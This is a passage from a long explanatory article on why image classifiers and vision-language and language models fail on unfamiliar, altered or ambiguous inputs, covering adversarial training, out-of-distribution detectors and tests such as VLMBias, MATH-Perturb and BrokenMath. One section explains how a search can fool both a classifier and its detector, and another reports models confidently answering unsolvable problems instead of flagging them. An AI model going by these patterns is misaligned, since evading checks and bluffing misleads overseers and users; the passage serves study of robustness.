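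Unfamiliar things are hardest to detect when they closely resemble a known category. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from 655 mislabelled photographs in ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 categories. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. EVA02-L accepted 65.0 per cent of these pictures, and the best of eight networks trained on ImageNet labels accepted 64.4 per cent. More than half of the pictures show a close relative of the category on the label, and the people who checked ImageNet had missed the mistakes too. By contrast, EVA02-L accepted only 1.2 per cent of the pictures in a test set of unfamiliar plants.

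### Inside and outside in many dimensions

A common way to distinguish inputs between the training examples from inputs outside them is to use the examples' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages with weights that are at least zero and sum to 1. Prediction is called interpolation for inputs inside the hull and extrapolation for inputs outside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with data such as pictures, new inputs almost never fall inside the hull.

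In a space with many dimensions, most of a shape's volume lies close to its surface. In a ball with d dimensions, the outer 1 per cent of the radius contains 1 − 0.99^d of the volume, which is 3 per cent for d = 3, 63 per cent for d = 100 and 99.996 per cent for d = 1,000. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that a model therefore has to extrapolate even on new data from the same source.

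Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about N examples drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new example almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of those N examples if N is well above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is well below it. For d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion examples. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) derives a similar exponential requirement for other distributions.

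Real pictures vary in fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, but their hull can still have many dimensions, just as the hull of a one-dimensional curve does if the curve bends in enough directions. Balestriero and colleagues also examined the 512 features that a trained ResNet-18 computes. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90 per cent of ImageNet test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures. The figure dropped to 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30.

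Accurate classifiers must therefore extrapolate almost all the time, at least in this geometric sense. The hull is also an odd test of familiarity. By definition, it contains a double exposure of a training picture of a horse and one of a ship, as well as the blurry average of all the training pictures, but a clear new photograph of a horse almost certainly lies outside it. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that this definition of extrapolation is a poor guide to how well a model will perform. Static is still an unusual input, but their result means that being outside the hull cannot explain why a network gets it wrong.

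### Drift towards the average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that in most of their experiments networks became less confident as inputs, such as distorted pictures, became less like the training data. Across eight data sets of pictures and text, outputs moved towards a constant close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each category in training, or 10 per cent each for the ten equally common categories of CIFAR-10.

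They traced this to the features inside the network, which are smaller for unfamiliar inputs. Trained layers respond mainly to the few directions in which training examples vary. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal. The output then depends increasingly on the constants that each layer adds, and in the trained networks these constants alone produced roughly the average answer.

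Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs sees a clear picture of a cat. It scores "cat" 4 points higher than "dog", which gives a confidence of 0.982. If a distortion halves the signal, the lead falls to 2 and the confidence to 0.881. At a quarter of the signal the confidence is 0.731, and with no signal it is 0.5. The network must still name one of the two animals, but its confidence shows that the answer is little better than a guess.

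These experiments mostly used altered or unusual versions of objects from the training categories, such as rotated digits, noisy cars and sketches of ImageNet objects, so they are weaker evidence about objects that belong to no category. The results are also averages, which can hide a minority of confident errors.

A network can become less confident and still grow more overconfident if its accuracy falls further than its confidence. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.70 while accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.40, for example, confidence goes from matching accuracy to exceeding it by 0.30. Hekler and colleagues found that confidence generally rose relative to accuracy on corrupted pictures.

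### Which strange inputs get confident answers

The theorem about ReLU networks and the drift towards the average don't conflict, because they concern different changes to the input. In a weighted sum, the signal depends on how large the features are and how well they line up with the weights. Scaling up an input far enough makes its features larger without spoiling their alignment, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows. Blurring or rotating a picture keeps its values within the same range and usually worsens the alignment, so the signal shrinks and the output drifts towards the average.

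A search can improve the alignment again. Kang and colleagues found that digits altered by the fast gradient sign method were an exception to the drift, because their features were larger than those of ordinary digits and the network's outputs moved further from the average. SPOOF probably works in a similar way, since it keeps only the changes that raise the target's score, but none of these studies measured the features of fooling images. When Gupta and colleagues instead edited blank pictures at random, making as many edits as their search had, the intended target came first about as often as expected by chance. Most strange pictures may therefore get unremarkable answers, even though a search can easily find exceptions.

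Choosing photographs by a network's confidence has much the same effect as searching for inputs that fool it. ImageNet-O contains the photographs that most misled ResNet-50, so the network may be less confident on unfamiliar photographs in general.

An unfamiliar input can also produce a strong signal by chance. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from their faces. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the average, but scattering extreme pixel values over them made the network's features larger and the estimated ages higher. The researchers suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise misled it through a shortcut, even though nobody had searched for an image that would fool it.

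## Detecting doubtful inputs and training against them

Developers can train a network differently so that it makes fewer of these errors. They can also leave the network unchanged and add a supervisor, a separate check that flags inputs for which the network's answer is unreliable. Most remedies target one kind of failure and do little about the others, and adversarial training can make another kind worse.

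### Training on the most damaging change

Ordinary training minimises the loss on pictures as they are. Adversarial training minimises it on the most damaging version of each picture:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with no value in δ larger than ε,

where θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss, and δ for the change to a picture x with label y. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with the iterated method, often in ten steps, every time it uses a picture. Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of such a training step at nine times that of an ordinary one.

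The earlier example with two features shows what this training changes. The best ordinary classifier combined a robust feature A with a fragile feature B and got 92 per cent of the cats and dogs right. If someone can change each feature by up to 0.2, its accuracy falls to 44 per cent, because a typical cat's B can drop from 0.1 to −0.1, the typical value for a dog. Adversarial training with changes of up to 0.2 gives B no weight. The new classifier gets 79 per cent right after the most damaging changes, but only 84 per cent right on unaltered inputs, because it no longer uses B.

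Real networks show the same pattern. Wu, Song and colleagues appear to have reported the best figures from 2025. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, they trained a transformer mostly on pictures from a diffusion model. The table compares their results with the top entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, for changes of up to 8/255. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred categories.

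| Pictures | Network | Right on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Top entry on RobustBench, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 82.45% | 44.07% |

The best ordinary networks reach 99.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96.08 per cent on CIFAR-100, according to *VanillaBench*. Part of their advantage over adversarially trained networks comes from design and extra data. When networks had exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

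Progress on robust accuracy has been slow. Wu and colleagues report a gain of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10, but that is over an older record, and their gain over Bartoldson and colleagues is about 1.3 points. The network MeanSparse once scored 75.28 per cent in the standard test, but a search better suited to its design lowered the figure to 73.10 per cent, according to a note on RobustBench. *VanillaBench* still quoted the higher figure in July 2026, and none of the networks in its main CIFAR-10 comparison was newer than 2024.

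### Whether scale closes the gap

More training data helps a lot at first. When Wu and colleagues trained only on real CIFAR-10 pictures, their network correctly classified 77 per cent of unaltered pictures and 57 per cent of pictures altered by the iterated method. With nine generated pictures for every real one, the figures rose to 94 and 74 per cent.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this could go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the formula

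loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains. The fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent. Even with unlimited data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors then in use. Their best network had taken a little over 10²¹. A forecast that goes so far beyond its data can easily be wrong, but it makes a quick solution through scale alone look unlikely. They also estimated that people would score only about 90 per cent, because some of the altered pictures no longer show the original category.

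Scale looks more helpful for text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained language models of different sizes to detect spam, then measured how much computation adversarial training needed to bring the success rate of a strong search below 10 per cent. That computation grew more slowly than model size. As a share of the original training computation, it fell from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest. But when the training used a weaker search, no model reached the target. Spam detection has only two categories, so the result doesn't contradict the forecast for pictures.

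Larger image models also seem to resist some disturbances without special training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the share of tests that fooled the models fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Those tests used masks, random changes and corruptions, which are much easier to resist than small changes chosen to do the most damage.

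A model can also spend more computation on each answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can make models that process both pictures and text considerably more robust, if their training has prepared them to use the extra computation. The paper also warns that adversarial training can harm performance on unaltered data.

Adversarial training also made digit networks miss more changes of category, so high robust accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned what its categories mean. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* draws the same conclusion for networks trained on ImageNet.

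### Low confidence on noise

Adversarial training tells a network nothing about pictures that belong to no category. Hein and colleagues added such pictures to training and penalised confidence on them. Their loss is

average of L(f(x), y) over the training pictures + λ · average of ln(highest confidence on z) over noise pictures z.

The second term is lowest when each of the ten categories gets a probability of 0.1. Half of the pictures in each training step were noise, made by blurring either random values or training pictures with their pixels shuffled. A stronger version first changed each noise picture by up to 0.3 per colour value, searching for the changes that made the network most confident, and then trained the network to be less confident on the result. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks.

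| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on the worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

Training on plain noise taught the network to recognise plain noise but little else near it. The stronger version also resisted a search of nearby inputs, and it lowered confidence on adversarial examples, even though training had included none. Its error rate on test pictures was 8.44 per cent, against 8.87 per cent for ordinary training. Because of the extra search, each training step takes about as much computation as in adversarial training.

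The method did not help with CIFAR-100 pictures, which show real objects from other categories. It also cannot stop ReLU networks from becoming highly confident when someone scales up an input without limit, although the input must be scaled up further. For a typical noise picture, the factor needed to reach 99.9 per cent confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

### A category for everything else

An extra category lets the network label an input "none of these". But an ordinary extra category is scored like the others, with a weighted sum of features plus a constant. Far from the training data, another category's score may grow faster, and the network will again assign high confidence to the wrong category.

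*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) changed the formula for the extra score to a sum of squared features with only positive weights. Suppose a network has a single feature of size g, an ordinary category scores 5g, and the extra category scores 0.1g². At g = 10 the scores are 50 and 10, so the ordinary category wins. At g = 100 they are 500 and 1,000, so the extra category wins, and its lead keeps growing as g increases.

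They proved that the probability of an ordinary category can then never approach 1 as an input is scaled up. For ReLU networks, the extra category eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction. The proof gives no distance at which this happens, so it guarantees nothing about pictures with valid colour values.

Any benefit on real pictures has to come from training. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 outside pictures as examples of the extra category, then set each network to accept 95 per cent of ordinary test pictures. A standard CIFAR-10 network wrongly accepted 51.1 per cent of the pictures in six unfamiliar test sets. An ordinary extra category cut this to 5.7 per cent and the squared version to 6.0 per cent, so the outside pictures account for most of the practical gain. Squaring provides the guarantee. On noise scaled up 10,000 times, the squared version accepted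 nothing, while the ordinary extra category failed in some training runs.

The choice of those pictures matters, because earlier attempts to use fooling images as the extra category had mixed success against new searches, including SPOOF.

### Blended pictures and human votes

For ambiguous inputs, the network should divide its probability between categories, which single labels rarely teach. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two pictures and mixes their labels in the same proportions. If λ is the share of the first picture, the loss is

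−λ ln p₁ − (1 − λ) ln p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two categories. It is lowest when p₁ = λ. For an equal blend, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.02 give 1.97, so an abrupt switch between two training pictures becomes expensive.

Mixup needs no new data and almost no extra computation, but Collins and colleagues found that its labels often differ from people's judgements of the same blends. Such blends are also rare outside training. Mixup may therefore make a network less confident in general without teaching it which pictures are ambiguous. Rashid and colleagues list it among the methods that adjust overconfidence, but note that these methods do not solve the problem on unfamiliar data.

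Human votes are a more direct source of graded labels, with each category's share of the votes as its probability. Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the CIFAR-10H votes in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). Wei and colleagues later found that training a network on people's answers brought its uncertainty about boundary digits much closer to people's. The main drawback is the number of votes needed. At CIFAR-10H's rate of 51 per picture, labelling the 1.3 million training pictures of ImageNet would take about 66 million votes.

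### Models that also learn what pictures look like

A classifier might recognise ambiguity without human votes if it also learned which pictures are likely. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested this with networks that use the same scores for both tasks. Besides the usual probabilities, the category scores s₁, s₂ and so on define an energy,

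E(x) = −ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … ),

and the network treats a picture with lower energy as more likely. Unlike softmax, the energy depends on the overall level of the scores. The scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give an energy of −2.4, while −98, −99 and −99.9 give 97.6, although both sets give the top category a confidence of 0.659.

Generative training lowers the network's energy for real pictures and raises it for pictures made by repeatedly adjusting pixels towards lower energy and adding some noise. A mixing weight sets how much this training counts relative to classification, from 0 for an ordinary classifier to 1 for a purely generative model. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks with the same design and data but different weights, and compared their probabilities with the CIFAR-10H votes. The probabilities matched the votes best at a weight of 0.8, without any human votes in training.

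A network can score better on their measure, cross-entropy, by being less confident overall as well as by being unsure about the right pictures, so part of the gain could come from lower confidence everywhere. A picture-by-picture correlation would separate the two effects. In five other comparisons with people, on things such as gloss, shape and which parts of a picture matter most, the best weight was between about 0.3 and 0.6. A developer would therefore have to choose which kind of human likeness matters. This training also takes a lot of computation and easily becomes unstable. For ImageNet, the researchers had to use compressed versions of the pictures.

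### Checks beside the network

A supervisor gives each input a doubt score and raises an alarm above some threshold. The car might then hand control back to the driver, or the scan might go to a doctor. There are several common kinds of score:

- Confidence scores use the network's own probabilities. The simplest looks only at the highest one. Others use the gap between the top two or the entropy of all of them, sometimes averaged over several networks.
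- Energy uses the scores before softmax, as above.
- Distance scores compare the activations inside the network with those of training pictures in the category it has chosen.
- Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder trained on the same kind of data. A picture that it rebuilds badly is probably unfamiliar.

Weiss and colleagues compared 16 supervisors, using networks trained on digits or on small pictures of clothes. They tested four kinds of doubtful input: ambiguous pictures from AmbiGuess, adversarial examples, corrupted pictures, and invalid pictures, which were clothes shown to a digit network and digits shown to a clothes network. The table gives results for digits first and clothes second. Each figure is the probability that a random doubtful input gets a higher doubt score than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

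| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Entropy over 20 networks | 0.97 / 0.89 | not tested | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| Distance to the chosen category | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

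The supervisors that best detected ambiguous inputs were worse at detecting the other three kinds, while the distance score was better at those three and worse at ambiguity. A shape halfway between 1 and 7 can closely resemble the training images, and a digit network can confidently classify a handbag as a 0. An autoencoder trained on digits could not rebuild clothes, so its reconstruction error flagged them as invalid, but one trained on clothes rebuilt digits too well for the error to flag them.

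The contrast on ambiguous pictures comes partly from the set-up. Weiss and colleagues included ambiguous pictures with graded labels in the training data, which made such pictures familiar and trained the networks to split their probability between categories. Without that training, distance scores might flag more ambiguous pictures and confidence scores fewer. The test sets were also simple, so the exact figures may not hold for large photographs.

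*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores, both based on the training examples nearest to an input in the network's features. One compares the chosen category with its strongest rival, and the other measures how rare such an input is within the chosen category. The method ranks test inputs by a weighted sum of the two scores so that people can find the network's errors sooner. It gave the best ranking in 14 of 18 settings across pictures and text. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures the gain was small, with a ranking score of 78.8 against 77.8 for entropy, where a random order scores about 50. The method scales both scores using the whole test set, so a live supervisor, which receives one input at a time, would need fixed reference values.

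Even a good supervisor can raise mostly false alarms when doubtful inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is doubtful, and a supervisor flags 90 per cent of doubtful inputs and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 doubtful ones and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are correct.

### Why detectors can fail too

A detector computes its doubt score from the same picture as the classifier, and often from the same features, so anyone who can search for a picture that changes the classifier's answer can in principle also require that it keep the doubt score low. The pictures that Sabour and colleagues altered produced such normal activations inside the network that a distance score would have had little to detect.

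Confidence scores can fail to expose altered pictures even when the alterations weren't designed to fool them. If the search for an alteration stops as soon as the network's answer changes, the picture is left near the decision boundary, where confidence is low. If the search continues, confidence in the wrong answer can approach 100 per cent. In the mixture of ordinary and altered CIFAR-10 pictures that Li and colleagues used, ranking by confidence scored 49.6, no better than a random order, and the best method scored only 56.4.

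In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors that developers can add to a finished network. They used pictures altered to fool the classifier but not the detector, and rated only two of the detectors as even partly robust. Both measure distance in the network's features, an approach that also did well in the comparison by Weiss and colleagues. The results don't show how well any of the detectors would handle pictures altered to fool the detector too, which is a harder test.

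### Remedies and failures side by side

The largest gap in the evidence concerns changes of meaning that a network misses. The supervisor studies did not test them, and a check that uses only probabilities cannot detect the pictures made by Jacobsen and colleagues, because they left every probability unchanged. The most direct evidence for a remedy comes from Rauter and colleagues, who trained a small network on both kinds of altered digit.

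In the table, a question mark means that the studies discussed here offer no direct evidence.

| Remedy | Small changes that flip the answer | Missed changes of meaning | Ambiguous inputs | Unfamiliar or unrecognisable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Helps, but lowers ordinary accuracy | Worse on digits, unclear on photographs | ? | Fewer confident regions, but no direct test |
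| Training on both kinds of altered digit | Helps | Reduces the harm from adversarial training | ? | ? |
| Low confidence on noise | Lowers confidence in some wrong answers | ? | ? | Helps with noise, not with similar objects |
| Extra category | ? | ? | ? | Helps, with a guarantee only far from the data |
| Mixup | ? | ? | Uncertain, as its labels often differ from people's | Does not solve it |
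| Human votes as labels | ? | ? | Helps | ? |
| Part-generative training | ? | More use of shape, but no direct test | Helps | Errors closer to people's on distorted pictures |
| Confidence supervisors | Catch weak changes, miss confident errors | Fail if the probabilities stay the same | Help | Help somewhat |
| Distance supervisors | Help, if the search does not target them | ? | Fail | Help |
| Reconstruction supervisors | Help, if the search does not target them | ? | Little better than guessing | Depends on the training data |

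## Whether language and vision-language models do better

The remedies for classifiers leave the classifier's task unchanged, but a language model has a different task. It receives text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as for a classifier, but the correct answer is the token that came next in the training text, so nobody has to label anything. A vision-language model does the same with pictures and text together.

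### Answers without a fixed list

A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, but it can combine tokens into any answer. A classifier of cats and dogs has to call a house a cat or a dog, whereas a vision-language model can answer "a house", "neither" or "too dark to tell". In principle, it can give every answer that a competent labeller can. It has also trained on far more varied data than any labelled dataset, so fewer inputs are unlike anything it trained on.

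Being able to answer "I don't know" helps a model only if training leads it to do so. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than a refusal earns. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing scores better on average than refusing only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.9 for c = 9. Training or selecting models on tests without such a penalty therefore favours guessing.

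More data can also make one kind of error more likely. Dogs have four legs in almost all training text and pictures, so a model can learn to answer "four" without counting. The kind of animal becomes a shortcut, like the grass under a cow, and causes an error only when the familiar fact is false. Researchers test for this by altering a familiar item slightly so that the right answer changes.

### Dogs with five legs

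Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, built a test called VLMBias from such pictures. It includes birds with three legs, mammals with five, an Adidas logo with four stripes, flags with an extra star and game boards with an extra row. Five leading models of early 2025, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the test itself they were right 17.05 per cent of the time on average, and 75.7 per cent of their answers matched the familiar version. The average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. On the other six tasks they averaged 11.4 per cent.

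Later tests found the same pattern. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) includes altered pictures for counting in its test, PriVE-Bench. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. They kept most of the numbers small so that few errors would come from difficulty with counting itself.

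| Test | Who answered | Right on ordinary pictures | Right on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriVE-Bench, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| CounterCount | 16 models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| CounterCount | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| CounterCount | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The figures for people are majority votes of 25 answers per picture, so they don't show individual mistakes. In VLMBias, people under time pressure scored between about 45 and 96 per cent. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main comparison, and 14 of the 16 were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the strongest models of late 2026 perform with reasoning switched on.

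Scores on VLMBias have risen quickly. GPT-5 reached 30.72 per cent in 2025, and Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SABRE*, report 60.3 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The second figure may include yes-or-no questions that the first leaves out, so the two are not strictly comparable. The VLMBias pictures had also been public for more than a year, and practice on similar pictures can raise a score without fixing the general problem. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn animals. Their accuracy rose from zero to between 22 and 35 per cent on the animals in VLMBias, but much less on its other subjects.

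Lan and colleagues also showed that new failures are still easy to find. A program generated unusual pictures, such as a furry mug or a laboratory with a toaster in place of the microscope, and kept only the questions about them that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong. After people checked and corrected the questions, six models from 2026 had average scores between 17.8 and 31.3 per cent. Because the questions were selected this way, the scores can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, as with ImageNet-O. The models also had to answer in a few tokens, without reasoning first.

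### Where the extra leg gets lost

Relying on a familiar fact can be sensible. Suppose that one photographed dog in a million has five legs, and that what a model detects in a picture is 10,000 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of four legs. If the model is warned that one picture in ten shows an altered, five-legged dog, the same evidence makes the odds about 1,100 to 1 in favour of five, so the warning should be enough to change its answer.

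Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models such a warning, telling them that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 4.3 percentage points, to 53.8 per cent. Sensible caution about reporting rare animals therefore explains few of the errors, unless the models barely detected the altered parts.

At least one small model did detect the extra legs. Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of the part of LLaVA-OneVision that processes pictures. It distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95 per cent of the time, and 89 per cent of the time on the last layer of the language model. The complete model scored 50 per cent, which is chance, and answered "four" for 99 per cent of the five-legged animals. Like the shape information that Cutler and colleagues recovered from ViT, information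 about the extra leg was present in the activations but hardly affected the answer. However, the classifier had trained on thousands of these pictures, so the result doesn't show that the model could easily have used the information.

The picture seems to trigger the familiar answer more than the question does. In CounterCount, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and making the models attend more strongly to those parts raised it by 3.3. Removing the background helped much more in VLMBias, where average accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent.

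The models in CounterCount wrongly gave the usual number of parts about two thirds of the time when a picture lacked a part, compared with 22 to 36 per cent when it had extra parts. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on average in the four open models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested with it.

### Mathematics problems with one condition changed

In text, the closest counterpart of an input between two categories is a near-copy of a memorised item. Suppose a problem and its answer appeared many times in training. A new version that changes one condition has almost the same wording, but it may need a different method and have a different answer. If the model still gives the old answer, its output has stayed the same when it should have changed, as in an invariance-based adversarial example. The new problem has one right answer, so it resembles a clear picture on the wrong side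 of a model's decision boundary more than an ambiguous shape halfway between 1 and 4.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an influential early test of this kind, turned school problems into templates in which a program can change the numbers and surface details. The models it tested generally did worse on the new versions, which suggested that they had partly memorised the originals. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the measurements for 15 small open models. All 15 still did worse on the variants, by about 5 points on average, but the drops for individual models changed a lot. Phi-3-medium's shrank from 6.5 to 2.8 points, and phi-2's grew from 11.6 to 20.3.

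If the original set contains 100 problems, as its whole-number percentages suggest, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points. A small drop in one model could therefore be due to chance. The 15 drops together are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because all the models answered the same original problems, which may have had easier numbers.

Changing a problem's numbers also leaves the solution method the same. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had experts write two new versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. The original method could still solve the simple version, but a few changed words made it fail on the hard version. The hard version's wording stayed so close to the original's that a similarity search almost always matched the two.

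| Model | Original problems | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table to give a presentation, sit next to each other. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 groups of neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a particular order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. This gives 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 orders qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in half of 20 attempts. In 30 per cent of its failures,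 it reduced the new condition to the old one and followed the original solution.

The overall drop in accuracy does not measure memorisation, because the hard versions need more difficult methods and would be harder even for a careful person. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 errors from each of o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed eight of o1-mini's and five of Claude's to memorised methods. These are few cases, but they are more direct evidence than the drop in accuracy.

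All those models date from early 2025 or before. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) studies newer open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, with a stricter definition. It considers only problems that a model solves every time, which removes the objection that the model could never solve them reliably. It then measures the largest drop in accuracy when the problems are rewritten in several ways, such as with new names, typing errors or irrelevant additions. A drop of at least 25 points marks the success as "spurious", and a drop of at most 10 points marks it as "robust". Taking the largest of several drops makes a "spurious" label more likely to arise by chance.

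Changing a condition can also make a problem unsolvable. *BrokenMath* (2025) altered competition theorems to make them false, then asked models to prove them. Models accepted the false statements more often when the original theorem was hard for them. In 2026, The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reported that models confidently answered problems that had no solution. The competent labeller would answer that the problem is faulty, which a language model can also write but often does not.

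### Correct definitions, wrong uses

A correct definition is usually good evidence that a person understands a concept, but Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that it can mislead when it comes from a model. They treat each possible understanding of a concept as a function f that marks every example as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct function. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will make the same mistake in every haiku. A few well-chosen questions, called a keystone, can therefore rule out all the usual human misunderstandings.

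A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation of the concept, f, still differs from the correct one, f*. Exams written for people are therefore unreliable tests of a model if it can misunderstand concepts in ways people don't.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged whether an example fits the concept about 28 per cent of the time. The paper reports this failure rate as 0.55 because it doubles the figure so that guessing scores 1.

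GPT-4o once correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency by having models produce examples and later judge them. On a scale where 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.03 and 0.04. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the average model at using concepts, failing 39 per cent of the generation tasks and 52 per cent of the editing tasks.

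The study's main weakness is that it did not measure how often people who can define these concepts make the same errors. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make. That is a fair answer for those cases, but the reported rates also include errors a person might make. The formal definition of understanding does not separate these two kinds of error either. A single wrong judgement makes f differ from f*, so a literature teacher who mislabels one slant rhyme would not count as understanding slant rhymes.

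A critic could also say that one definition is too weak a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required several correct classifications, and counted a model as understanding the concept only if it answered ten further questions correctly. The results improved only modestly. However, a model with a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time, so occasional errors lower the score sharply.

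The seven models are old by late-2026 standards, so these rates do not describe current ones. More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games whose rules a model has to discover by playing. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that one action rotates objects but did not grasp how the game worked. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout, a similar old game. These are single runs, but they show newer models finding a correct rule without being able to use it and mistaking an unfamiliar input for a familiar one.

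### Theorems with no answer to recall

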